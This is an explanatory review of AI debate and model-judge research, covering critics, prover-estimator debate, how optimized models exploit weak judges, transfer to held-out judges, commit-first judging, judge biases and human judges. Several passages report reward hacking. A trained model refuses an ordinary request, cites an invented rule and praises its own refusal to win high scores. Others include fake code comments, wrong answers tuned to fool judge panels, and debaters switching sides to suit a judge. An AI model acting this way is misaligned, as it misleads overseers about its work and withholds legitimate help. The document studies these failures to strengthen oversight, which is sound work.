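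Suppose, for example, that the judge gives a correct solution a score of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.95, so selecting by the judge's score alone picks the wrong one. After three different critiques, the correct solution scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the wrong one scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The correct solution now wins on average, 0.8 to 0.6. If the critic always uses its most damaging critique, the correct solution still wins, 0.7 to 0.1. In this example, adding a critic is enough to change the outcome, and optimizing the critic doesn't change it further.

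The main experiment produced a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B judged them. The team chose 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, covering programming, visual grid puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. On the programming problems, stronger selection against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimizing against a weak judge does not always lower accuracy, at least with this much selection.

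Adding an unoptimized critic repaired the damage on the programming problems. The proposer won less often but was correct more often. The critic also reduced judge exploitation on the Lean proofs. Adding the critic helped more than letting the proposer think longer without one on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

Rebuttals further improved accuracy on programming and grid puzzles, but on Lean they reduced accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate. The extra turn apparently helped the proposer defend proofs that did not work. Whether a reply protects a judge may therefore depend on the task, and the DeepMind result for mathematics may not hold for other tasks.

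Optimizing the critic made no detectable difference to proposer accuracy on average. Accuracy improved on five of the ten programming problems, where selection favored critiques that gave a concrete input on which the program failed. It fell on another problem, where even the selected critiques contained no working counterexample. The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, because it used few questions and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too weak, for a stronger critic to matter.

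A follow-up by one of the researchers explains the null result more specifically. Even the unoptimized critic's score is an average over many critiques of the same solution. This averaging helped a lot, while giving more weight to the most damaging critiques added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. In the DeepMind training, by contrast, the proposer's reward for a solution came from a single critique, and averaging happened only gradually, over many updates. A critic in training may therefore be less helpful at first than Arcadia Alignment's unoptimized one.

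In preliminary runs at DeepMind, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic at all, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. One likely reason for the difference is that a proposer can learn over thousands of training updates which errors a frozen critic tends to miss. The critics' abilities may also matter, since Arcadia Alignment's critics were much stronger than its judge, and Elasky and colleagues saw a benefit only from critics that outperformed the judge.

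Arcadia Alignment's result is good evidence that an ordinary critique can correct a judge's errors when the critic is clearly the better model. It only weakly supports the claim that optimizing the critic is unnecessary, because best-of-n can't reproduce the effects of long training against a fixed critic.

### When the players fail to learn

A protocol can also be designed to remove the reward for attacking true claims. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability seems most wrong and breaks it down the same way. This repeats until a claim is simple enough for a trusted judge to check. The protocol is meant to stop a prover from winning with obfuscated arguments.

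In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) rewarded their estimator for accuracy by training it to minimize the squared difference between its probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a claim is true, the penalty is 0.01 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.81 for a probability of 0.1. Unlike the critics in the DeepMind and Qwen experiments, the estimator isn't rewarded for judging a correct claim false.

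Guan and Hou tested the protocol on QuALITY stories using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger model checked the final claims. The estimator's errors fluctuated throughout training and did not steadily fall, and the 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator gave all the smaller claims probabilities near 50%.

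The researchers describe the result as a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, and report that the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or fell into uninformative strategies. The measurements provide little evidence of exploitation. The KL divergence between the 1-billion-parameter prover and its original version barely changed, so the prover had hardly learned anything, including how to exploit the estimator. The researchers updated it only once every five iterations, for at most 100 iterations, so it had at most about 20 updates in which to learn.

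The cause could still be structural, as Guan and Hou believe, since the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models did no better. But those models are also small, and training the largest for 120 iterations took four days. The researchers list model size, shallow debates and noisy feedback among the likely causes. They did not test whether the protocol resists hidden flaws. Their experiment shows that rewarding the opponent for accuracy is not enough to make debate work when the players can't yet break a claim into relevant parts or judge whether those parts are true.

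## Do arguments tuned to one model judge also win over others?

The direct test of whether a debater exploits a quirk of one judge is to compare its win rates before and after optimization under both that judge and a held-out one. Suppose its win rate against a fixed opponent rises from 50% to 80% with the original judge, but only from 50% to 65% with the held-out judge. The 15-point difference could come from a quirk of the original judge. But a held-out judge that agreed with the original in half of the debates and guessed in the rest would also produce 65%. To rule this out, experimenters need to know how accurate the held-out judge is.

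Even if win rates rise equally under the judge used for tuning and a held-out judge, the arguments could be misleading both. Better evidence of truth-seeking would be that the held-out judge becomes more accurate when both sides of the debate are optimized.

### A second judge for trained debaters

Arnesen and colleagues tested this by judging their trained debaters and consultants with both the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo used in training and an unmodified GPT-4o. Across the debaters' training checkpoints, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The researchers suggest that the debaters were learning generally useful ways to argue, while the consultants were learning what convinced one particular judge.

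A correlation across checkpoints measures whether the checkpoints that do well with one judge also do well with the other, not how much of the gain carries over. Suppose five checkpoints win 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of their debates with the training judge, and 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54% with the second. The correlation is 1, but the gain is 40 percentage points with the training judge and only 8 with the second. Checkpoints from a single training run also tend to change steadily in one direction, so even a weak effect on the second judge can produce a high correlation.

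The contrast with consultancy is more informative, but the two correlations, 0.98 for debate and 0.51 for consultancy, aren't fully comparable. The consultants' win rates ranged only from 36% to 50%, while the debaters' ranged from 31% to 67%, and a narrower range lowers a correlation when the noise stays the same. By a rough calculation, this would reduce 0.98 to about 0.89, so it can't explain the whole drop to 0.51. The rest could come from noisier measurements, or from a second judge that agrees with most consultants and so leaves them little room to improve.

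Arnesen and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that the debaters relied mainly on a quirk of the fine-tuned judge, though both judges are OpenAI models. They report the debaters' win rates with GPT-4o as judge but not GPT-4o's accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o also got more answers right.

### Other judges, other selectors

Khan and colleagues measured the accuracy of three model judges on the same debates. GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments, so Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were held-out judges. All three were more accurate with stronger debaters. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater strength, and its ratings separated the debaters more widely than the weaker judges' ratings did.

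This is better evidence than a correlation between win rates. But the debaters differed mainly in their underlying models, so Claude 2.1 may have been responding to some debaters' better reading comprehension rather than to arguments that GPT-4-Turbo had selected.

In a separate comparison, several model judges read the same transcripts, in which GPT-4-Turbo debaters had chosen the best of 16 arguments. Each judge did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. So arguments selected to persuade GPT-4-Turbo were useful to other models too, although the comparison doesn't show whether the selection made them more useful.

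Khan and colleagues also kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but changed the selector to GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that turns a model into an assistant. Accuracy was lower than when the selector matched the judge, and it rose less clearly with debater strength. The researchers attribute this to the two models' different preferences. If they are right, some of the original gain depended on fitting the arguments to the judge.

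GPT-4-Base may simply have been a worse selector. When Khan and colleagues tried it as a judge, its position bias was so strong that it always chose answer A. This bias need not affect selection directly, because the candidate arguments all defend the same answer from the same position, so it would shift their scores together. But a model that depends so heavily on position may respond only weakly to the arguments. The researchers also plotted the new accuracies against the debaters' old Elo ratings, even though a different selector could have changed how persuasive each debater was.

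Even if the arguments were fitted to the judge, those chosen by the other selector may have contained just as much evidence. In the earlier toy model, a judge's score is the sum of evidence and quirk. Suppose the true side leads by 0.5 and a different selector responds to the same evidence but has its own quirk. Both selectors then raise the evidence in the chosen arguments by the same amount, but the judge's accuracy rises from 60% without selection to about 68% with the matching selector and only about 61% with the other. The matching selector chooses arguments that fit the judge's quirk for both sides, so the quirk is less likely to decide the debate than with the other selector, which leaves that fit to chance.

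Testing two selectors with each of two judges would help separate these explanations. If GPT-4-Base is a poor selector, the arguments it chooses should do worse with both judges. If each selector fits arguments to its own preferences, its choices should do best when the same model is also the judge.

### Do judges favor their own model family?

In the replication on school mathematics, two judges sided most often with a debater from their own model family, even though much more capable models were also debating. Khan and colleagues found that changing the judge altered the ranking of their 20 debaters, but they saw no clear sign that judges ranked debaters higher for sharing their base model.

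Family preference should have little effect on judge accuracy in self-play, because both debaters are the same model. But it makes a held-out judge from the same family a weaker test.

Related models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were individually more accurate. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since better models may prefer a wrong answer that is closer to the truth than the others.

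Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps only up to a point. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these ten judges, that is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise reports that a panel from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best single member at judging how sentences relate in meaning.

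Both studies measured the errors that judges make on ordinary material. Optimization can also produce material that exploits those shared errors.

### Wrong answers that convince several judges

Zhou tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered each problem several times and judged its own answers without access to the correct one. It was then trained on pairs of answers to prefer the one it had accepted over the one it had rejected. A separate program checked the final answers against the correct ones, but the model never received the results.

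After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low and leave plenty of room to exploit the judge. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

Zhou then showed the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

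| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose for every judge, by 20 to 25 points for the larger Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. The strict panel's 55% acceptance rate was only 11 points higher than before training, when the judges already accepted many wrong answers. These figures come from the training run with the smallest effect on the panel, and the average across three runs was 65%. The panel includes the training judge's own model, so it isn't fully held out.

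After training, all three judges on the panel accepted the same 581 wrong answers. Judges with the same acceptance rates but independent errors would all have accepted about 497. Most of the unanimous mistakes therefore arose because each judge accepted so many wrong answers, and only about 84 reflect a further tendency to make the same mistakes.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that training causes the transfer. Zhou used Gemma 3 12B as both the model in training and its judge. In three of five runs, Gemma learned to exploit its own judgments, so acceptance rose but accuracy did not. Qwen3-4B then judged answers from two of those runs and from one run where Gemma had not learned to do this. Qwen's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 35% to more than 60% in the first two and fell slightly in the other.

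Using several judges as the training reward made the problem worse. Zhou rewarded the model only for answers that all three panel members accepted, which encourages errors that convince all three. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Plausibility as a shared weakness

Zhou's explanation is that judges without a reference solution rate how plausible an answer looks. If judges respond to similar signs of plausibility, a wrong answer that looks better to one will usually look better to the others.

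Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of two judges accepts 90% of these and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of all the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong answer 25% of the time, but because they respond to the same cue, both accept it 41% of the time. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, this rises to 81%. Zhou assumes that the judges share such a cue and proves a more general version of this result for every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never leads to a rejection.

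An argument can win over several judges because they share a weakness, and a trick that works on several judges is more dangerous than one that works on a single judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained against small judges that reason before scoring learned to win over stronger judges without giving better answers, while models trained against judges that do not reason won over only the judge they were trained against. If high correlation between judges were the standard, the first group would have looked better.

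Zhou's judge hears only one side, as in consultancy, and Zhou notes that an opponent in a debate could expose the error. The figures above therefore don't predict how often debaters will mislead a second judge, but they show why a second judge's approval needs to be checked against correct answers.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a way to reduce errors by judges that can solve the problem themselves. The judge must first write down its own answer, and it accepts the proposed answer only if the two match. In a test on 128 problems, this reduced the acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer, without making it commit to one, left the figure at 71.9%.

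The remedy works because the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes errors itself, which was about 7% of the time here. When Zhou used a version of this check as the training reward, hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

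Having the judge answer first is much less useful when the judge can't solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far the acceptance rate exceeded the correctness rate. Answering first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

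*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search repeatedly generated programs and kept those that scored best on visible tests and with the judge. On a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. Having the judge write its own solution first reduced both numbers to zero. On a task about reading durations, however, it raised the number from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other, because the judge's solution was wrong. In one of these runs, the final programs were exactly as correct as the judge's solution.

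A smaller model can be the better judge if it makes different mistakes. When Gozel repeated the interval search with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, without requiring it to answer first, only 4 of 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Haiku solved the task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in one of three. A held-out judge is therefore most useful when it can do the task itself, but debate is meant for tasks where such a judge may not exist.

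### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Debaters can also adapt to a judge without any training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports an experiment with four models on 145 moral and other subjective questions. The researchers first recorded which side each model favored. They then described a judge whose character conflicted with that view and asked the model which side it would rather defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they were given no description of a judge.

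Having an opponent did not reliably stop the models from switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Switching is a concern for protocols in which a proposer chooses its own answer, because it might choose the one a known judge already prefers. The experiment doesn't show whether switching helps a model persuade the judge, because the actual judge had no assigned character and was told to remain objective. The questions also had no correct answers, so the researchers could not measure accuracy.

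The same study shows that results can depend heavily on the judge and the question it has to answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, debaters won more often when arguing for what they believed. GPT-5-chat, which compared individual arguments for qualities such as clarity and relevance, preferred those that models had written against their own beliefs. Haiku also tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who was arguing, with an average agreement of 78% to 86% across repeated trials. The researchers suspect that Haiku's prior views strongly influenced its verdicts. If so, a judge with different views could have reversed many of them.

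## Which judges are hardest to exploit, and what protects them?

Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favored longer arguments, favored answers in a certain position, were overconfident, and sometimes believed quotes that had failed the quote check. Debaters can exploit the length and quote biases more easily than the position bias, because they control how much they write and what they quote, while the experimenters decide whose answer comes first. Position bias therefore mainly adds noise to the reward.

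### Four biases and their controls

Khan and colleagues measured the effect of length in a six-player tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. Elo ratings rose with length. This may be partly because longer arguments have room for more evidence, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to separate from a judge's preference for length itself. They had the same trouble with critique-and-refinement, which produced much longer arguments that won more often. They therefore asked for 100 words and rejected any argument with fewer than 70 or more than 150. The DeepMind experiments later used a similar limit for critics.

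The judge read each transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time, to control for position bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest bias. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when swapping the answers changed its verdict, but in 25% of cases it was still more than 98% sure. Averaging over both orders keeps position bias from inflating the measured accuracy, but it doesn't help the judge identify the right answer when its verdict depends on the order. A judge that always chose answer A would score exactly 50%.

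The researchers calculated the judge's confidence from the probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo gave to answers A and B. The judge was overconfident in every protocol: it was right less often than its confidence implied. Many errors remained even when the researchers kept only verdicts above a strict confidence cutoff, especially in consultancy. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every cutoff.

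The judge trusted unverified quotes even after the researchers had told it not to, which was a form of sycophancy. The quote checker requires an exact match with the story, except for punctuation and capitalization. The researchers also revised the judge's prompt to make it more skeptical of quotes that failed this check.

### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested how much the judge depends on quotes by having best-of-16 debaters use only quotes, only arguments in their own words, or both. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotes alone. The pattern was the same in consultancy.

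Prose helps the false side more than quotes do, because a debater with the wrong answer can write any explanation it likes but can quote only passages that exist. Best-of-16 may make this worse, because it selects the most convincing prose for both sides. The researchers kept the prose arguments anyway, because they make a debate easier for people to follow.

A verified quote can still mislead, because the checker only confirms that the words are in the story. A debater can leave out the next sentence even if it reverses the quote's meaning. In a debate the opponent can quote that sentence, but consultancy has no opponent to do so.

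When a task has no text to quote, the judge needs another way to check claims. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. In Arcadia Alignment's programming example, the critic won by giving a false value for the right answer to a small case. A trusted solution to that case would have exposed the mistake. Without such a tool, the judge has to check the claim itself or trust the debater.

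### Votes, examples and fine-tuning

Khan and colleagues also tried to improve the judge by taking the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, which raised its accuracy in debate by 4 percentage points. Three votes were enough, provided the judge reasoned step by step and sampled with some randomness. In consultancy, voting made the judge slightly less accurate.

Voting reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If a judge has a 60% chance of giving the right verdict on a question, the majority of three independent votes is right about 65% of the time. If its chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. A debater that has learned to exploit the judge increases the number of questions on which the judge is usually wrong. Votes from different models help only if the models don't share a weakness, and the models on Zhou's panel shared one.

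Showing GPT-4-Turbo up to four example debates with the correct verdicts raised its accuracy by about 6 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse with examples.

Whether fine-tuning helped GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge depended on what it was trained to write. Khan and colleagues used 569 examples from debates between people. The model became about as accurate as Claude 2.1 when they trained it to give only the correct answer, but it became less accurate when they trained it to reproduce the human judges' reasoning as well. They suspect that imitating human reasoning kept the model from learning to weigh the arguments itself.

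Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge because the original model agreed too readily with consultants, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat, and because its stated probabilities were overconfident. They trained it on human verdicts instead of correct answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated on new debate and consultancy transcripts. It was best calibrated when the researchers used the probability it assigned to each debater's name instead of the confidence it wrote down.

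Calibration matters because the debater is trained on differences in the judge's confidence. An overconfident judge might give two speeches 0.99 and 0.98 where a better-calibrated one would give them 0.80 and 0.60. The debater would learn almost nothing from the smaller difference.

People can give verdicts on questions whose answers nobody knows, but a judge trained on human verdicts also learns people's mistakes. The judge is also frozen once the debaters' training starts, and they may find arguments unlike any in the transcripts it learned from.

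### Does reasoning protect a judge?

In each of the next three experiments, all from 2026, a single model learns to win a judge's approval, with no opposing debater to point out its errors.

Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason before scoring an answer with judges that score it immediately. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Three other models then learned to write answers that these small judges scored highly, and gpt-oss-120b scored those answers too.

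Every model trained against a judge that didn't reason eventually exploited that judge. Its reward approached the maximum while its score from the large judge fell. Bigger judges only delayed this, and penalizing the model for moving too far from its original version didn't prevent it.

When models were trained against judges that reasoned, the large judge's scores kept rising, but the earlier comparison of judges showed that this did not mean the answers were better. In the case the researchers examined most closely, the model refused the user's request, cited an invented rule against it, and then added a favorable review of its own refusal. The large judge accepted this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The same small model scored 89.6% on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

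The table shows how well five of the small judges agreed with the large one on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with the large judge | Large judge's scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the large judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, learned to reason by trial and reward | 86.0 | Stayed low |
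| 4B, learned from the large judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, learned from the large judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't predict what happens in training. The judge with the highest agreement was among those whose models failed with the large judge, while one of those with the lowest led to high scores. The last two judges both copied the large judge's reasoning. They may have copied its weaknesses too, so that a trick that worked on the copy also worked on the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also worked on GPT-4.1.

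More reasoning slowed exploitation. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring gave high rewards sooner than one that wrote about 200. But a judge that takes longer to exploit is not necessarily safer if the trick that eventually works also fools the judge used to check the results.

An opponent could have pointed out that the model had refused an ordinary request. The DeepMind proposer used a similar trick, writing fake comments, but stopped once it had a critic.

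### The judge's ability or the gap?

Debate is supposed to let a weak judge supervise a stronger model. Its prospects depend partly on whether the judge's own ability or the gap in ability between the judge and the model drives exploitation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics against eight frozen judges. The judges had no reference solution and answered yes or no without reasoning first.

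In one comparison, the judge with the greater size advantage over its model was easier to exploit, which suggests that the size gap was not the most important factor. A 3-billion-parameter judge supervised the smaller model and was 6.3 times its size. The share of wrong answers this judge rejected halved after about 26 training steps. A 7-billion-parameter judge supervised the larger model and was 4.9 times its size, and its share took about 90 steps to halve.

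Within each model family, larger judges also held up better. Against the smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one went from 45% to 99%. But size alone is a poor guide across families. A Llama judge and an OLMo judge, both about the size of the largest Qwen judge, ended up accepting 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

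Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were less exploited afterwards, with a rank correlation of −0.69. With only 12 pairings of model and judge, Wang could not formally show that ability mattered more than the gap. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model, and the exception solved problems about as well as the model did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they supervise. In the DeepMind experiments, weakening the judge made exploitation faster but also widened the gap, so those results don't show which of the two matters more.

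In Wang's experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy in mathematics by about 5 percentage points, but no judge's rewards produced a detectable improvement. Many of the errors the judges missed were simple. In one solution, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted this, though a critic would only have had to point to the last addition to expose the error.

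Wang also showed some of the successful wrong answers to a Llama judge. Answers that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those that fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges sometimes did. As in the experiment on reasoning, a better judge may be harder to exploit, but the tricks that fool it are more likely to work on other judges.

### Predicting which weakness a model will find

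A judge may have many weaknesses that a model never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which weakness a model would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of empty answers, such as meaningless text or a bare claim to be correct. Their judges compared each answer with the correct one, which a debate judge doesn't have, but several still accepted some of the empty answers.

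A model can learn a trick only if it happens to try the trick and the judge rewards it. The researchers therefore calculate each trick's exposure, the number of times per training step that it should earn a reward:

exposure = responses per step × how often the model tries the trick × how often the judge accepts it.

Each of their training steps used 256 responses. Suppose the judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the trick appears in only 1% of responses. Its exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9, or about 2.3. A second trick that works only 30% of the time but appears in 4% of responses has an exposure of about 3.1, so the model should learn the second trick first.

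Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Testing the judge for weaknesses without looking at the model would have predicted the wrong trick in half of those 12 runs.

The original model produced the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added examples of them to an earlier stage of training to get these results. Without the added examples, the results did not appear within 300 steps. Longer training, or a model with more varied outputs, might produce tricks that are not on the list.

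All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a share q of them, the push toward each accepted response is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The push is about 1.9 at q = 0.2, which was typical of hard problems, and about 0.7 at q = 0.65, which was typical of easy ones. It is larger on hard problems because a trick that works stands out more when honest attempts usually fail. That is bad for debate, which is meant for hard problems.

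These experiments also show that fine-tuning a judge risks making it easier to exploit. One fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%, but it accepted two of the tricks on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The smallest judge, a half-billion-parameter model specialized in checking answers, was the hardest to exploit and accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems. But a judge like this needs the correct answer to compare against.

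In two runs, the researchers automatically rejected the model's usual trick. This delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the model began using a different one.

The same audit could be useful before debate training, but Lyu and colleagues did not test that. Researchers would have to measure how often a tactic works when the judge also sees the opponent's reply, and repeat the audit as the opponent improved.

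### When a critic makes up for a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied debate itself, without training any of the models. Debate beat consultancy in three of their five pairings. The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
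|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. The changes in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

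Only three of the five pairings benefited. The benefit depended on the critic being better than the judge at classifying solutions, which it was not in the last two rows. In all five pairings, the debater was better than the judge at solving problems and better at recognizing a correct solution than at producing one, so neither fact explains the difference.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. The critic's ability therefore seems to limit the judge's, and the judge also repeats the critic's mistakes. In these pairings, the critic mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and seldom invented flaws. The critics in the DeepMind and Qwen experiments learned to invent flaws when they were rewarded for winning. A judge that follows its critic this closely would be vulnerable if training changed the critic in the same way.

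The judge's habit of checking could protect it, but we can't tell from these results how much, because in both failed pairings the judge did less checking of its own and the critic also offered no advantage. Zhou's judges had to solve the problem before giving a verdict, and this kind of checking helped only when they could solve it.

The critic's advantage came from more than extra text. When the researchers added a second independent consultant to consultancy on the programming tasks, the judge did not improve significantly in either pairing they tested, and in one it got worse.

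Elasky and colleagues recommend testing, before relying on debate, whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Both tests are fairly easy to run, but the first needs problems with known answers that resemble the ones debate will be used on. Such problems may be hard to find for debate's intended uses.

### What each protection costs

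| Protection | Where researchers tested it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word limits | Debate | Three candidates for every argument needed, and less room to explain |
| Both answer orders | Debate | Twice as many verdicts |
| Verified quotes | Debate | Very little computing, but a trusted text to quote from |
| Majority of three votes | Debate | Three times as many verdicts |
| Fine-tuning on human verdicts | Debate | Many hours of human judging |
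| A judge that reasons | Training without an opponent | About as many GPUs for the judge as for the model |
| A larger judge | Training without an opponent | More computing for every verdict |
| An audit before training | Training without an opponent | About 5% as many responses as a training run, and a list of known tricks |
| A single critique | Debate without training | One more response per solution, and a critic better than the judge |

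The judge that reasons uses the most compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run it and another 32 to train the model, for about 120 hours. They also tried a judge that compares answers in pairs, but models exploited it too, and it took roughly six times as long because it had to compare every response with every other response to the same problem.

Human verdicts are the hardest to scale. The study by Khan and colleagues took more than a thousand hours of people's time, and Arnesen and colleagues could reuse its results only because their own debates were about the same kind of stories.

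Repeating a cheap judge's verdict costs much less. Arcadia Alignment paid about $3 to score 50,000 debates. Judging each debate in both orders, with three votes per order, would take 300,000 verdicts and cost about $18 at the same price per verdict.

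## Would the gains survive with human judges?

Researchers can test whether arguments optimized for a model judge also help people by showing people the debates. Khan and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo debaters that chose the best of 16 arguments.

### Debates selected for a model, judged by people

The human judges were more accurate than the model judge under every protocol.

| Protocol | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo judge |
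|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| No help | 60% | 48% |

Debate was 28 points better than no help for both human and model judges. The figure for people is approximate because nobody could judge the same question twice, so the unaided verdicts came from a separate batch of 24 questions. Consultancy misled people much less than it misled the model, so debate beat consultancy by only 10 points for people, compared with 22 for the model.

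Khan and colleagues hired 30 people at $35 an hour and trained them for a week on easier questions with known answers. They then dropped those who agreed least with the other judges or wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They didn't use correct answers to choose the judges, because they wanted a method that would also work when the correct answers are unknown.

The main test took four weeks and produced 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Judges read a finished transcript in some debates and consultancies, and could question the models between rounds in others. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions, but those who questioned the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read.

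Human judges gave the wrong verdict in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these cases and found that many had more than one cause. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes, often missing one that would have settled the question. The selector comparing the 16 arguments had no access to the story either, so it couldn't detect that all of them lacked the decisive passage. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. In consultancy, the usual problem was that the judge couldn't get a consultant arguing for the wrong answer to reveal the evidence against that answer.

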